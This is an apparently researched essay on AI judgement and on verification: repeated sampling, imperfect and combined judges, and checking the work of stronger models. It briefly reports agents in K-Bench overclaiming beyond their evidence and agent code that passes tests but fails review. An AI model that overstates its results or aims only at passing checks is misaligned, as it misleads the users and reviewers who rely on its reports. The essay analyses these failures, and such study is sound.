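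A cleaner experiment would start with a model that anyone can download. Researchers would train one copy further on only mathematics and code, and compare it with the original on forecasting questions, whose answers don't depend on anyone's taste.

Freelance projects are also easier than a funder's decision in two ways. First, the client has already decided what is worth making, so an agent that can produce an excellent floor plan from a brief may still be unable to judge whether the building should be built. Second, the grader sees the finished product, so the work can be checked without a long wait, although checking it takes considerable effort.

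Automatic checks can miss a lot in software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that code written by agents often passed all the tests but very rarely passed human review. Reviewers may reject working code because other programmers can't follow it or because it duplicates something the project already has. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. That is clearly well above "very rarely", but the two evaluations used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of progress.

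A software maintainer's standards are a fairly good example of judgement, since they include guesses about what will cause trouble later. But maintainers work on the same code every day and see many of their mistakes. Kahneman and Klein would therefore expect their intuitions to be better than a grant reviewer's, and a model trained to please maintainers would learn from better judgement than one trained to please grant reviewers.

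### What scientists ask agents to do

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests that have no answer key. The requests were the opening messages, with any attached files, from 178 real sessions on K-Dense Web, a commercial service for scientists. A typical user might send a table of gene activity and ask which genes differ between two groups, and whether a difference between batches of samples is real. Nine models attempted every request, for a total of 1,602 runs.

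Three language models read what each agent had written, opened the files it had produced and scored it on eight criteria. A score of 8 out of 10 was supposed to mean work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04 (confidence interval 7.80 to 8.23), but two of the three graders scored Claude Opus 5 higher. No model reached 8 with all three graders.

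The agents scored higher on communication than on scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22, and this was true of each of the nine models. The most common fault was claiming more than the work supported, which graders recorded in 31.4% of assessments. In 47.9% of runs, the agent produced no file.

Overclaiming is partly a failure of judgement, because the agent has to decide how much its evidence supports before anyone else has checked. Training on final answers could leave this problem untouched, since it rewards a correct answer whether or not the agent admits which steps were weak. A user who reads only the fluent summary will tend to trust the agent most where it has made mistakes without disclosing them.

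These figures are a rough guide at best. The graders disagreed about how strict to be, and no scientists did the same tasks for comparison, so a score of 6.22 might be respectable. Language models may also recognise clear writing more easily than sound analysis, which would produce the same gap even if the agents did both equally well. The agents could not ask the user questions, although a good consultant would often begin with one. Brueckner and colleagues work for the company that runs K-Dense Web. The models ran without the company's tools, so the scores don't advertise its product, but the company benefits if plain models look inadequate.

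### AI doing AI research

AI research mixes checkable work, such as writing code, with decisions about what to study, so it is a natural place to look for carry-over. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

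*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes this estimate as one of several measures that outsiders could track. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate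 Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

Neither number measures judgement. METR's estimate tracks how quickly models improve on tasks with clear answers, and that improvement comes from people and AI together. Models could improve twice as fast because AI runs more experiments, while people still choose which ones to run. More experiments also give researchers quicker feedback, which may be improving their own judgement.

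Anthropic's estimate does not weight tasks by importance. If ten of a laboratory's 1,000 tasks in a year were decisions about what to study, AI could lead the other 99% while people made every important choice. The ratings also come from the same family of models whose contribution they measure. To find out whether Claude chooses experiments well, the company would have to record which ones Claude would have picked, then run some of those its researchers turned down.

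OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. That doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's models would choose badly, since the company might want people to be in control.

Tasks can be hard for AI agents even when the results are easy to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures from November, in which its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model, even though code of that kind is usually easy to test.

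Benchmarks also overstate what agents can do in a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task, measured in human working time, that agents complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Poor judgement could explain part of that gap, but so could vague instructions, enormous old codebases and information that exists only in a colleague's head. The comparison can't separate these causes.

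### Progress below the pass mark

METR has tried to test judgement more directly. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

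The models' designs have improved. A year earlier METR rated their work on this task "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar". A researcher who checked only whether a design was worth using would have seen no change for most of that time, and could have concluded that the models' rapid gains at code were not carrying over.

Another researcher explored this effect in a small experiment that asked 12 models, spanning about three years from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the 2018 experiment, a small network acts as the judge and learns to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two programs then debate, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to the judge, choosing each pixel by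 searching ahead through possible moves. Each model made three attempts at the reproduction, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements for a correct version each attempt met.

GPT-3 went wrong almost immediately. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the debate correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo often left the hardest parts blank. OpenAI's o1 was the first to write a real search and debate, which it did in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle errors. In one case, a missing minus sign on the liar's turns made the two programs cooperate instead of compete. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors worked, including all three by GPT-5.6.

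Judged by whether the experiment worked, almost every model failed until GPT-5, and then the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Judged by the number of requirements met, the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. Simple arithmetic produces a jump like this. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with the same probability, its results would look like this:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
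|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | less than 0.01% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Between the second row and the last, the average number of requirements met rises by less than three, while the chance of complete success rises from 4% to 87%. METR's researchers may be seeing something similar when they reject every AI-designed test. The designs could be getting steadily better while each still has one fault that makes it useless.

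The researcher goes further and argues that a task may look unverifiable today because models are bad at it, rather than because of anything about the task. In 2023 this task would have looked impossible to train on with automatic rewards, because the attempts were too poor for a check to distinguish between them. Once models produced partly working versions, the same 14 requirements separated good attempts from bad ones.

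The experiment is good evidence for marking work in parts, but much weaker evidence that tasks become verifiable as models improve. The number of the 14 requirements that models met rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, so the list could already separate early models. A check that gave only a pass or a fail would not have worked in 2023, but someone with the list could have rewarded partial progress even then.

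The task was also checkable from the start, because it has a published description and a known result, and the person who wrote the requirements knew what a correct version looked like. Later models may have read the paper, or other people's code for it, during training. With only one task and one marker, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from memory, or whether it would have been as steady on another task.

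Grant proposals are hard to verify for a different reason. The TASTE researchers disagreed partly because they weighed the criteria differently, and better proposals wouldn't have resolved that disagreement. Nobody could write 14 requirements for a project worth funding that every reviewer would accept. If a panel did agree on a list, it might well include already having a dataset, and the small-language project would fail that requirement.

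Parts of the decision can be graded with a checklist. A funder could mark whether a model flagged a sample that was too small, cited earlier work correctly, or mistook a problem's symptom for its cause, as the agents in *ForeSci* often did. Training on those parts would probably make a model read proposals more carefully, but the funder would still have to find out separately whether it picked better projects.

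## Choosing among many outputs with an imperfect verifier

If a model has an excellent idea for a research project once in fifty attempts, a funder could ask it for fifty ideas and keep the best one. This method, called repeated sampling, is attractive where verification is sparse because it needs no new training data and could produce results well above the model's usual level. But a person or program has to recognise the excellent idea among the fifty.

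### Coverage rises while selection stalls

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling could improve the performance of the models of the time. One test used real faults in software projects, where a test suite can check each repair. A model that fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt fixed 56% with 250 attempts, while the best system using a single attempt fixed 43%.

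They also tried 128 mathematics problems for which the model had no automatic check. A small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.44% in 10,000. The researchers then chose a final answer in three ways: by majority vote, by taking the answer that a learned judge scored highest, and by a vote weighted by the judge's scores. The method that improved most chose the right answer to 40.50% of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.41% with 10,000. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts (the paper's abstract says several hundred).

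*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) attributes the gap between coverage and voting to their different limits. Coverage is limited by which answers the model can produce at all, whereas voting succeeds only when the model's most common answer is right. Voting therefore can't find a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts.

A better verifier might have found more of the right answers. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to easier school problems and found it sound in over 90% of cases, even on problems the model rarely solved. So most of the right answers were not lucky guesses, and a careful reader could have told them from the wrong ones more reliably than the learned judge in the experiment did.

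*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that more sampling supplies candidates but not the information needed to choose between them. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a test, a proof checker or a reviewer who knows the subject. It also has to concern the candidates being compared. A check that works only on finished work may not help in choosing between unfinished pieces, such as the proposals a funder must compare.

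### How far to trust an accepted answer

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Even software tests fall short of a 100% TPR. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

Suppose a share *p* of the generator's answers are correct. Then a share *p* · TPR of all its answers are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*) · (1 − TNR) are wrong and accepted. The accuracy of the accepted answers is the first share divided by the total:

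accuracy = *p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · (1 − TNR))

The table compares two verifiers. The lenient one accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. The strict one accepts only 45% of correct answers but rejects 99% of wrong ones.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Accuracy after the lenient verifier | Accuracy after the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98% |
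| 20% | 69% | 92% |
| 2% | 16% | 48% |

If one idea in fifty is worth funding, a judge that is right 90% of the time about both good and bad ideas will produce a shortlist of mostly bad ones. A strict judge that rarely accepts bad ideas produces a much better shortlist, even if it rejects more than half of the good ones. That loss is acceptable when a model can always generate more ideas, but it would be a poor way to treat human applicants, who may have spent months on a proposal.

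More attempts can't raise these percentages. If a model keeps answering one problem until the verifier accepts something, each attempt has the same *p* and faces the same verifier, so an answer accepted on the thousandth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify*, gives the chance of submitting a right answer with up to *N* attempts as

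accuracy × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*),

where *s* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. The second factor is just the chance that it accepts anything at all. With the lenient verifier and *p* = 20%, the chance of submitting a right answer is 18% with one attempt, 54% with five and 66% with ten. It reaches 69% with twenty and stays there, while coverage has already reached 99%.

### When wrong answers carry a cost

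Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this limit in practice. They had models of varying ability write short programs and used the ordinary tests for each task as the verifier. They then used much larger sets of hidden tests to check which of the accepted programs worked. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also removed the decimal part of each number, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

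Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some models' passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let those models catch up. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code. The formula suggests that part of the effect is arithmetic. A weaker model has a lower *p*, so even if the tests caught the same share of every model's mistakes, a larger share of its accepted programs would be wrong.

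The researchers then counted each accepted right answer as a gain, each accepted wrong answer as a loss, and no answer as zero. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When a wrong answer cost four times what a right one was worth, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models whose results they highlight. (Some models got worse much more slowly with extra attempts, and when errors were cheap their best number was far higher. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.)

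Extra attempts do harm because problems differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones at once, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where it is more likely to produce a wrong answer that passes. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with rates estimated for a small Llama model. It solves 58% of problems with probability 0.87 and the other 42% with probability 0.13, and the tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones. The first four attempts then go as follows:

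| Attempt | Problems that get a right answer | Problems that get a wrong answer | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does more than about five times as much harm, the user is better off not asking.

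A funder should therefore trust a recommendation less if the model had to try many times before the judge accepted anything. Most users never see the number of attempts, although it would be easy to report.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Learned judges often give each answer a score, and the user keeps the answer with the highest one. This is called best-of-*N* selection. Reddy M and Karmakar prove a simple result about it in their paper on training with late results. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, and measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the two are jointly normal, meaning that they follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, then

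quality = *ρ* × score + noise,

where the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score doesn't favour good or bad noise, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is *ρ* times the expected highest score. A perfect judge has a *ρ* of 1, so an imperfect judge gets exactly *ρ* times a perfect judge's gain.

| Number of candidates | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with *ρ* = 0.5 |
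|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

With *ρ* = 0.5, choosing from 100 candidates gives an answer better than about 89% of them, and choosing from 1,000 raises that to about 95%. A perfect judge could reach about 95% with only 12 candidates.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since one grant reviewer's scores correlate about that well with the average of a very large panel. For a funder with such reviewers, better judging helps much more than extra proposals. Averaging three reviewers' scores raises the correlation to 0.71, so three reviews of each of 100 proposals would give a gain of 1.77. One review of each of 1,000 proposals would give a gain of 1.62 and take more than three times as much reviewing. These gains are in the panel's opinion of the proposals, which may differ from their quality.

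Software verifiers can have similar correlations. In *UniScale* (2026), a verifier's scores for 105,840 answers had a 0.51 correlation with correctness. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would score the right one higher about 81% of the time. The rule about gains doesn't strictly apply there, because the answers are either right or wrong, not spread along a bell curve.

The rule can fail badly in either direction. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a judge whose scores for artificial programs correlated at about 0.50 with their real quality. When it chose from 4,096 candidates, its choices were only 0.32 times as good as a perfect judge's. Language models that scored real code without running it had a correlation of about 0.12, but their choices from 32 candidates were 0.74 times as good as a perfect judge's.

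This happens because a correlation describes all the candidates, while selection depends on the few at the top. The language models gave many programs similar scores, which lowered the correlation, but they ranked the best programs fairly well. The other judge made systematic mistakes, and a large pool is likely to contain candidates that benefit from them. A rank correlation, used in place of the ordinary one, predicted the language models' results to within about 4%, but it worked less well for the artificial programs.

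In a simpler version of the artificial task, the quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell. With 2,048 candidates, the chosen program was only slightly better than one picked at random. In the larger version, quality levelled off instead of falling, and with a stronger judge it kept improving throughout.

This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the judge. In the tests with real code, the researchers looked at problems where some attempts were better than others. On 13% of these, 32 ordinary attempts included a program that the weaker judge scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but whose real score was at most 0.2. If a funder asks for enough ideas, some will happen to be the kind its judge overrates, and the judge will rank those first.

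### Combining weak verifiers

Several judges combined might be good enough where one is not. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 learned judges. A simple average worked poorly because some of the judges were much worse than others. Weaver estimates how good each judge is, without an answer key for most questions, and gives more weight to the better ones.

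It does this by looking at how often the judges agree. Let *π* be the share of answers that are correct. If two judges make their mistakes independently, the share of answers that both accept is

*π* · TPR₁ · TPR₂ + (1 − *π*) · (1 − TNR₁) · (1 − TNR₂).

The left-hand side of this equation is how often both judges accept, which Weaver can count without knowing which answers are right. Every pair of judges gives more equations of this kind, and a small labelled sample gives *π*. With enough judges, Weaver can estimate all the rates by finding the values that best fit the equations.

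It then combines the verdicts using Bayes' rule. Suppose 20% of candidates are correct, or odds of 1 to 4. If a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of incorrect ones accepts an answer, the odds are multiplied by nine (0.9/0.1) to 9 to 4, or 69%. If a second, independent judge of the same quality also accepts it, the odds become 81 to 4, or 95%. But if the second judge always copies the first, its verdict adds no information and the probability stays at 69%.

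The researchers tested Weaver on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, using 100 answers to each question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Simple average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect verifier (coverage) | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the gap between voting and coverage, and slightly outscored OpenAI's o3-mini (86.7%), a much stronger model than the one writing the answers. So the plateau that Brown and colleagues found came partly from the selection methods they tried, and a better verifier can raise it. Running all 33 judges takes a lot of computing, but a small model trained to copy Weaver's scores kept about 98% of its accuracy and used 99.97% less computing for checking.

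Weaver needs some labels. With a standard cut-off for turning the judges' scores into verdicts, it averaged 79.0%. Labelling 1% of the questions, often only five to ten, raised this to 84.5%, and labelling 5% raised it to 87.5%. Labelling more than that didn't help. Weaver needed few labels, but all of these questions have answer keys, which grant proposals lack.

Weaver also has trouble on very hard questions where few of the candidate answers are right. This is a serious drawback for a funder looking for one excellent idea among fifty.

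The independence assumption is doubtful too. Iyengar examined eight of the judges on mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of them. A typical judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, so if their mistakes were independent, six or more would have accepted only about 15%. Weaver's success shows that its weights can be useful even when the assumption is false, but its confidence in wrong answers that most of the judges accept will be too high.

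The two papers also disagree about Weaver's results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% accuracy. Iyengar used the scores they released, with answers from a slightly older Llama model, and found that the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time. That is less than the 46–49% he got with a single judge, and about the same as taking the first answer. On mathematics, picking answers by the same scores was right 86–93% of the time. Neither paper explains why the GPQA results differ, so Weaver's result there needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it for harder kinds of judgement.

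### Dividing effort between sampling and checking

With a fixed budget, every extra candidate leaves less for checking. Iyengar's October 2026 paper looks for the best division between generating and checking, using published answers and verdicts from older models. Its method, SPLIT, uses a pilot with known answers to estimate how hard the problems are and how often the verifier errs. It then applies formulas like the ones above to predict which combination of models, attempts and checks will do best on new problems.

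In every setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division chosen with hindsight. Each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. "Always use the strongest model", for example, lost about 12 points on mathematics, mostly because the smallest budgets didn't cover even one answer from that model but did cover three from a smaller one.

Simple rules fail largely because they treat errors as independent. One small model solved mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once, but the real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model gained 1.6 points instead of the five expected if the two failed independently, because it tended to get stuck on the same problems.

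Adding more judges can also fail to help. The formula for accepted answers depends on the verifier only through the ratio (1 − TNR)/TPR, so extra checks help only if they lower that ratio. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with the majority verdict of nine. On mathematics, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1%, and 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. The ratio therefore rose slightly, and accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and accuracy rose by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

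How strict the verifier should be depends on how many candidates there are. When software agents made one attempt at each repair, filtering the results with a learned judge cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and had no alternatives to choose from. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

*Give Up to Get More* (2026) finds that, when a limited number of attempts is divided between problems, the hardest should get the most only if the budget is large compared with the difficulty. Otherwise, problems of middling difficulty should get the most attempts, and the hardest should get few or none. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, one small model's share of problems solved rose from 14% to 27% when a related model's record was used to identify hopeless problems in advance. But this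 works only if the verifier accepts wrong answers much less often than the generator produces right ones, which is seldom true of research ideas.

The pilot is the hardest part of SPLIT to copy where verification is sparse. It has to resemble the real work. When Iyengar used a small pilot of old systems to predict how newer ones would do, every method failed badly. The pilot's labels also have to be right. If a funder used its panel's opinions as labels, SPLIT would find the most efficient way to match those opinions.

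Waiting for funded projects to finish shows how accurate the panel's acceptances were but doesn't reveal either of its two rates, so it isn't enough either. In the earlier example of 200 unconventional proposals, 6 of the 10 that the panel funded succeeded, so its acceptances were 60% accurate. But if about 80 of the other 190 would have succeeded too, as the lottery suggested, the panel's true positive rate was 6 out of 86, or about 7%.

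## Verifying the work of stronger models

A verifier's true positive and true negative rates depend on whose answers it checks. Both rates can change when a stronger model writes the answers, so a check that caught most mistakes last year may catch few of them now.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with GPT-4o and 14 models that were free to download. Each model answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. Each then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models without seeing the correct answers.

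Verifiers were slightly better at recognising right answers from stronger generators, but much worse at catching wrong ones. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. The researchers compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the drop isn't just a result of strong models failing on harder problems. These two figures may exaggerate the drop, though, because Qwen3-32B is from the same model family as the verifier and Llama-3.1-8B isn't.

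### What a check adds as answers improve

Suppose a weak generator is right 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 68% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 40% to about 65%. Now suppose a strong generator is right 80% of the time, and the same verifier accepts 98% of its right answers but rejects only 17% of its wrong ones. Keeping the accepted answers then raises accuracy only from 80% to about 82.5%.

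Of every 100 answers from the strong generator, 20 are wrong. The verifier rejects three or four of those, along with one or two right answers. If it still rejected 68% of wrong answers, accuracy would reach 92.5%. The strong generator is still the better choice because its unchecked answers are more accurate than the weak generator's checked answers. But checking the strong generator's answers barely improves accuracy, and users may trust them too much because a verifier has passed them.

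Checking can bring a weak generator's accuracy close to a stronger one's. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

A better verifier didn't help much with strong generators. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the difference between them shrank as the generators improved. Neither verifier raised a strong generator's accuracy by more than about 10 points.

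### Why verifiers miss errors and reject right answers

Weak models often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic errors or never give a final answer. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for these faults in 98,782 wrong answers, and found fewer of them in answers from stronger models. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason correctly from that mistake, so every later step looks sound. A grant panel could face the same difficulty if its reviewers usually spot weak projects by their muddled aims and careless budgets, because they will lose those clues once models write the applications.

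Verifiers also reject correct answers, mostly on hard problems. They tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong will reject a generator's correct answer. On the harder problems, GPT-4o's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of its false rejections, so the rest must have had other causes.

This habit can make a verifier worse than a coin flip. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, because none matches its own, and accepts the half of the wrong answers that match. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Verifiers did score below 50% on the hardest language-reasoning questions.

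On hard mathematics problems, which the 15 models solved 10–30% of the time on average, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 as verifiers became more capable. This limit may not be permanent. Zhou and colleagues point out that even the best verifiers could solve no more than about 60% of these problems themselves. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with the verifier's own ability, so a newer model that finds today's hard problems only moderately difficult may judge them better.

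GPT-4o came out in 2024, and all of these questions had known answers. Two models that reason at length before judging also had more trouble with errors from stronger generators. But it is easier for a verifier to compare final answers than to assess a written argument.

### Frontier models as judges of proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Mathematicians with PhD-level training had marked each proof, separating fatal errors from slips that were easy to repair.

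| Model | Undergraduate problems it proves correctly | Valid proofs it accepts | Invalid proofs it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved nearly three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b but was no better at rejecting invalid proofs. Among 11 models tested on doctoral-level problems, those that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it penalised something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation.

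Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge, so these rates would probably be higher on ordinary proofs. The scores show that frontier verifiers miss plausible errors. Because the scores pool the work of several generators, they don't show whether verifiers miss more of these errors as generators improve.

Some correct verdicts also lacked sound reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but this fell to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if the reasons for it were sound. Someone who used its comments to repair a proof would often fix the wrong thing.

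Models also differ widely in how strictly they judge proofs. *LemmaBench* (2026) had models prove 358 lemmas, small results from research papers, and judge the proofs. GPT-5 accepted 3% of the proofs by Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted at least 17% of the proofs by each model it judged. A laboratory could therefore report very different progress depending on which judge it chose.

How well a model can verify a stronger model's work depends partly on its instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at checking competition proofs, though their verdicts varied more when they checked the same proof again. Better instructions closed the gap, so the small models already had the mathematical ability to check these proofs.

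### Errors that models share

A second model is most useful as a check when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Pramana* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same family agreed more often. On a four-option question, two models that chose their wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

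Suppose a verifier checks a generator's answers by solving each problem itself and comparing results, and it also fails 70% of the problems the generator got wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the verifier accepts 42% of the generator's mistakes (0.7 × 0.6). If they match a third of the time, it accepts 23%. Two models with the same ability can therefore differ greatly in how many of a particular generator's mistakes they catch.

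*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared a model judging its own answers with a group of other models choosing the answer they agreed on. The group did better on all seven benchmarks when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the answers. In another test, a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking beat a single-model verifier by 2 to 27 percentage points. Even frontier models make mistakes different enough that their agreement is informative, although some of the gain may have come from the panel's greater ability.

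The second model can come from the same company. In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) ran a proof-writing system on 300 tasks from theoretical computer science, once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The first run solved 54% of the tasks and the second 55%. They then had one model criticise the other's proof eight times, and used its verdicts to choose between the two proofs. This raised the score to 71.0%, close to the 72.3% that perfect choices would have given. On the 107 tasks where exactly one proof was right, the system chose it 103 times.

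By contrast, when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated verdicts on that proof all agreed 93.4% of the time.

In a very small experiment, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that an expensive frontier judge praised a bug in how a program handled touching intervals. When asked to do the task itself, the judge succeeded once in three attempts, and its programs contained versions of the same misconception. A cheaper judge succeeded all three times and was much harder to fool. A developer can therefore test a judge on a few similar tasks with known answers before relying on it, which in this case cost about 15 pence.

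### Judges that can't see the source

Some errors can't be detected from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one of them gave a price range.

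Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. Without the source material, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, not much better than guessing. With it, even the worst judge scored 0.775, and the best scored 0.795. Giving the judges only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of their ability to find errors.

A judge without the right material can also make an answer worse. In one test, a system revised its work using comments from a judge without access to the instructions the work had to follow, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise, without giving it any comments, raised the share to 87%. The researchers work for an AI company, and most of their numerical predictions failed, but they report those failures and the effect of supplying the source is large.

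The same problem affects judges of AI research. Of the 24 research systems Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% had explained how they checked that a result was new. A model that judges the finished paper can't tell whether the agent ran one experiment or picked the best of fifty.

A correct reference, where one exists, can help a judge a great deal. Paparas and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, grade the proofs in their benchmark by comparing each with the published proof. The model agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, although the researchers seem to have tuned its instructions on those same proofs.

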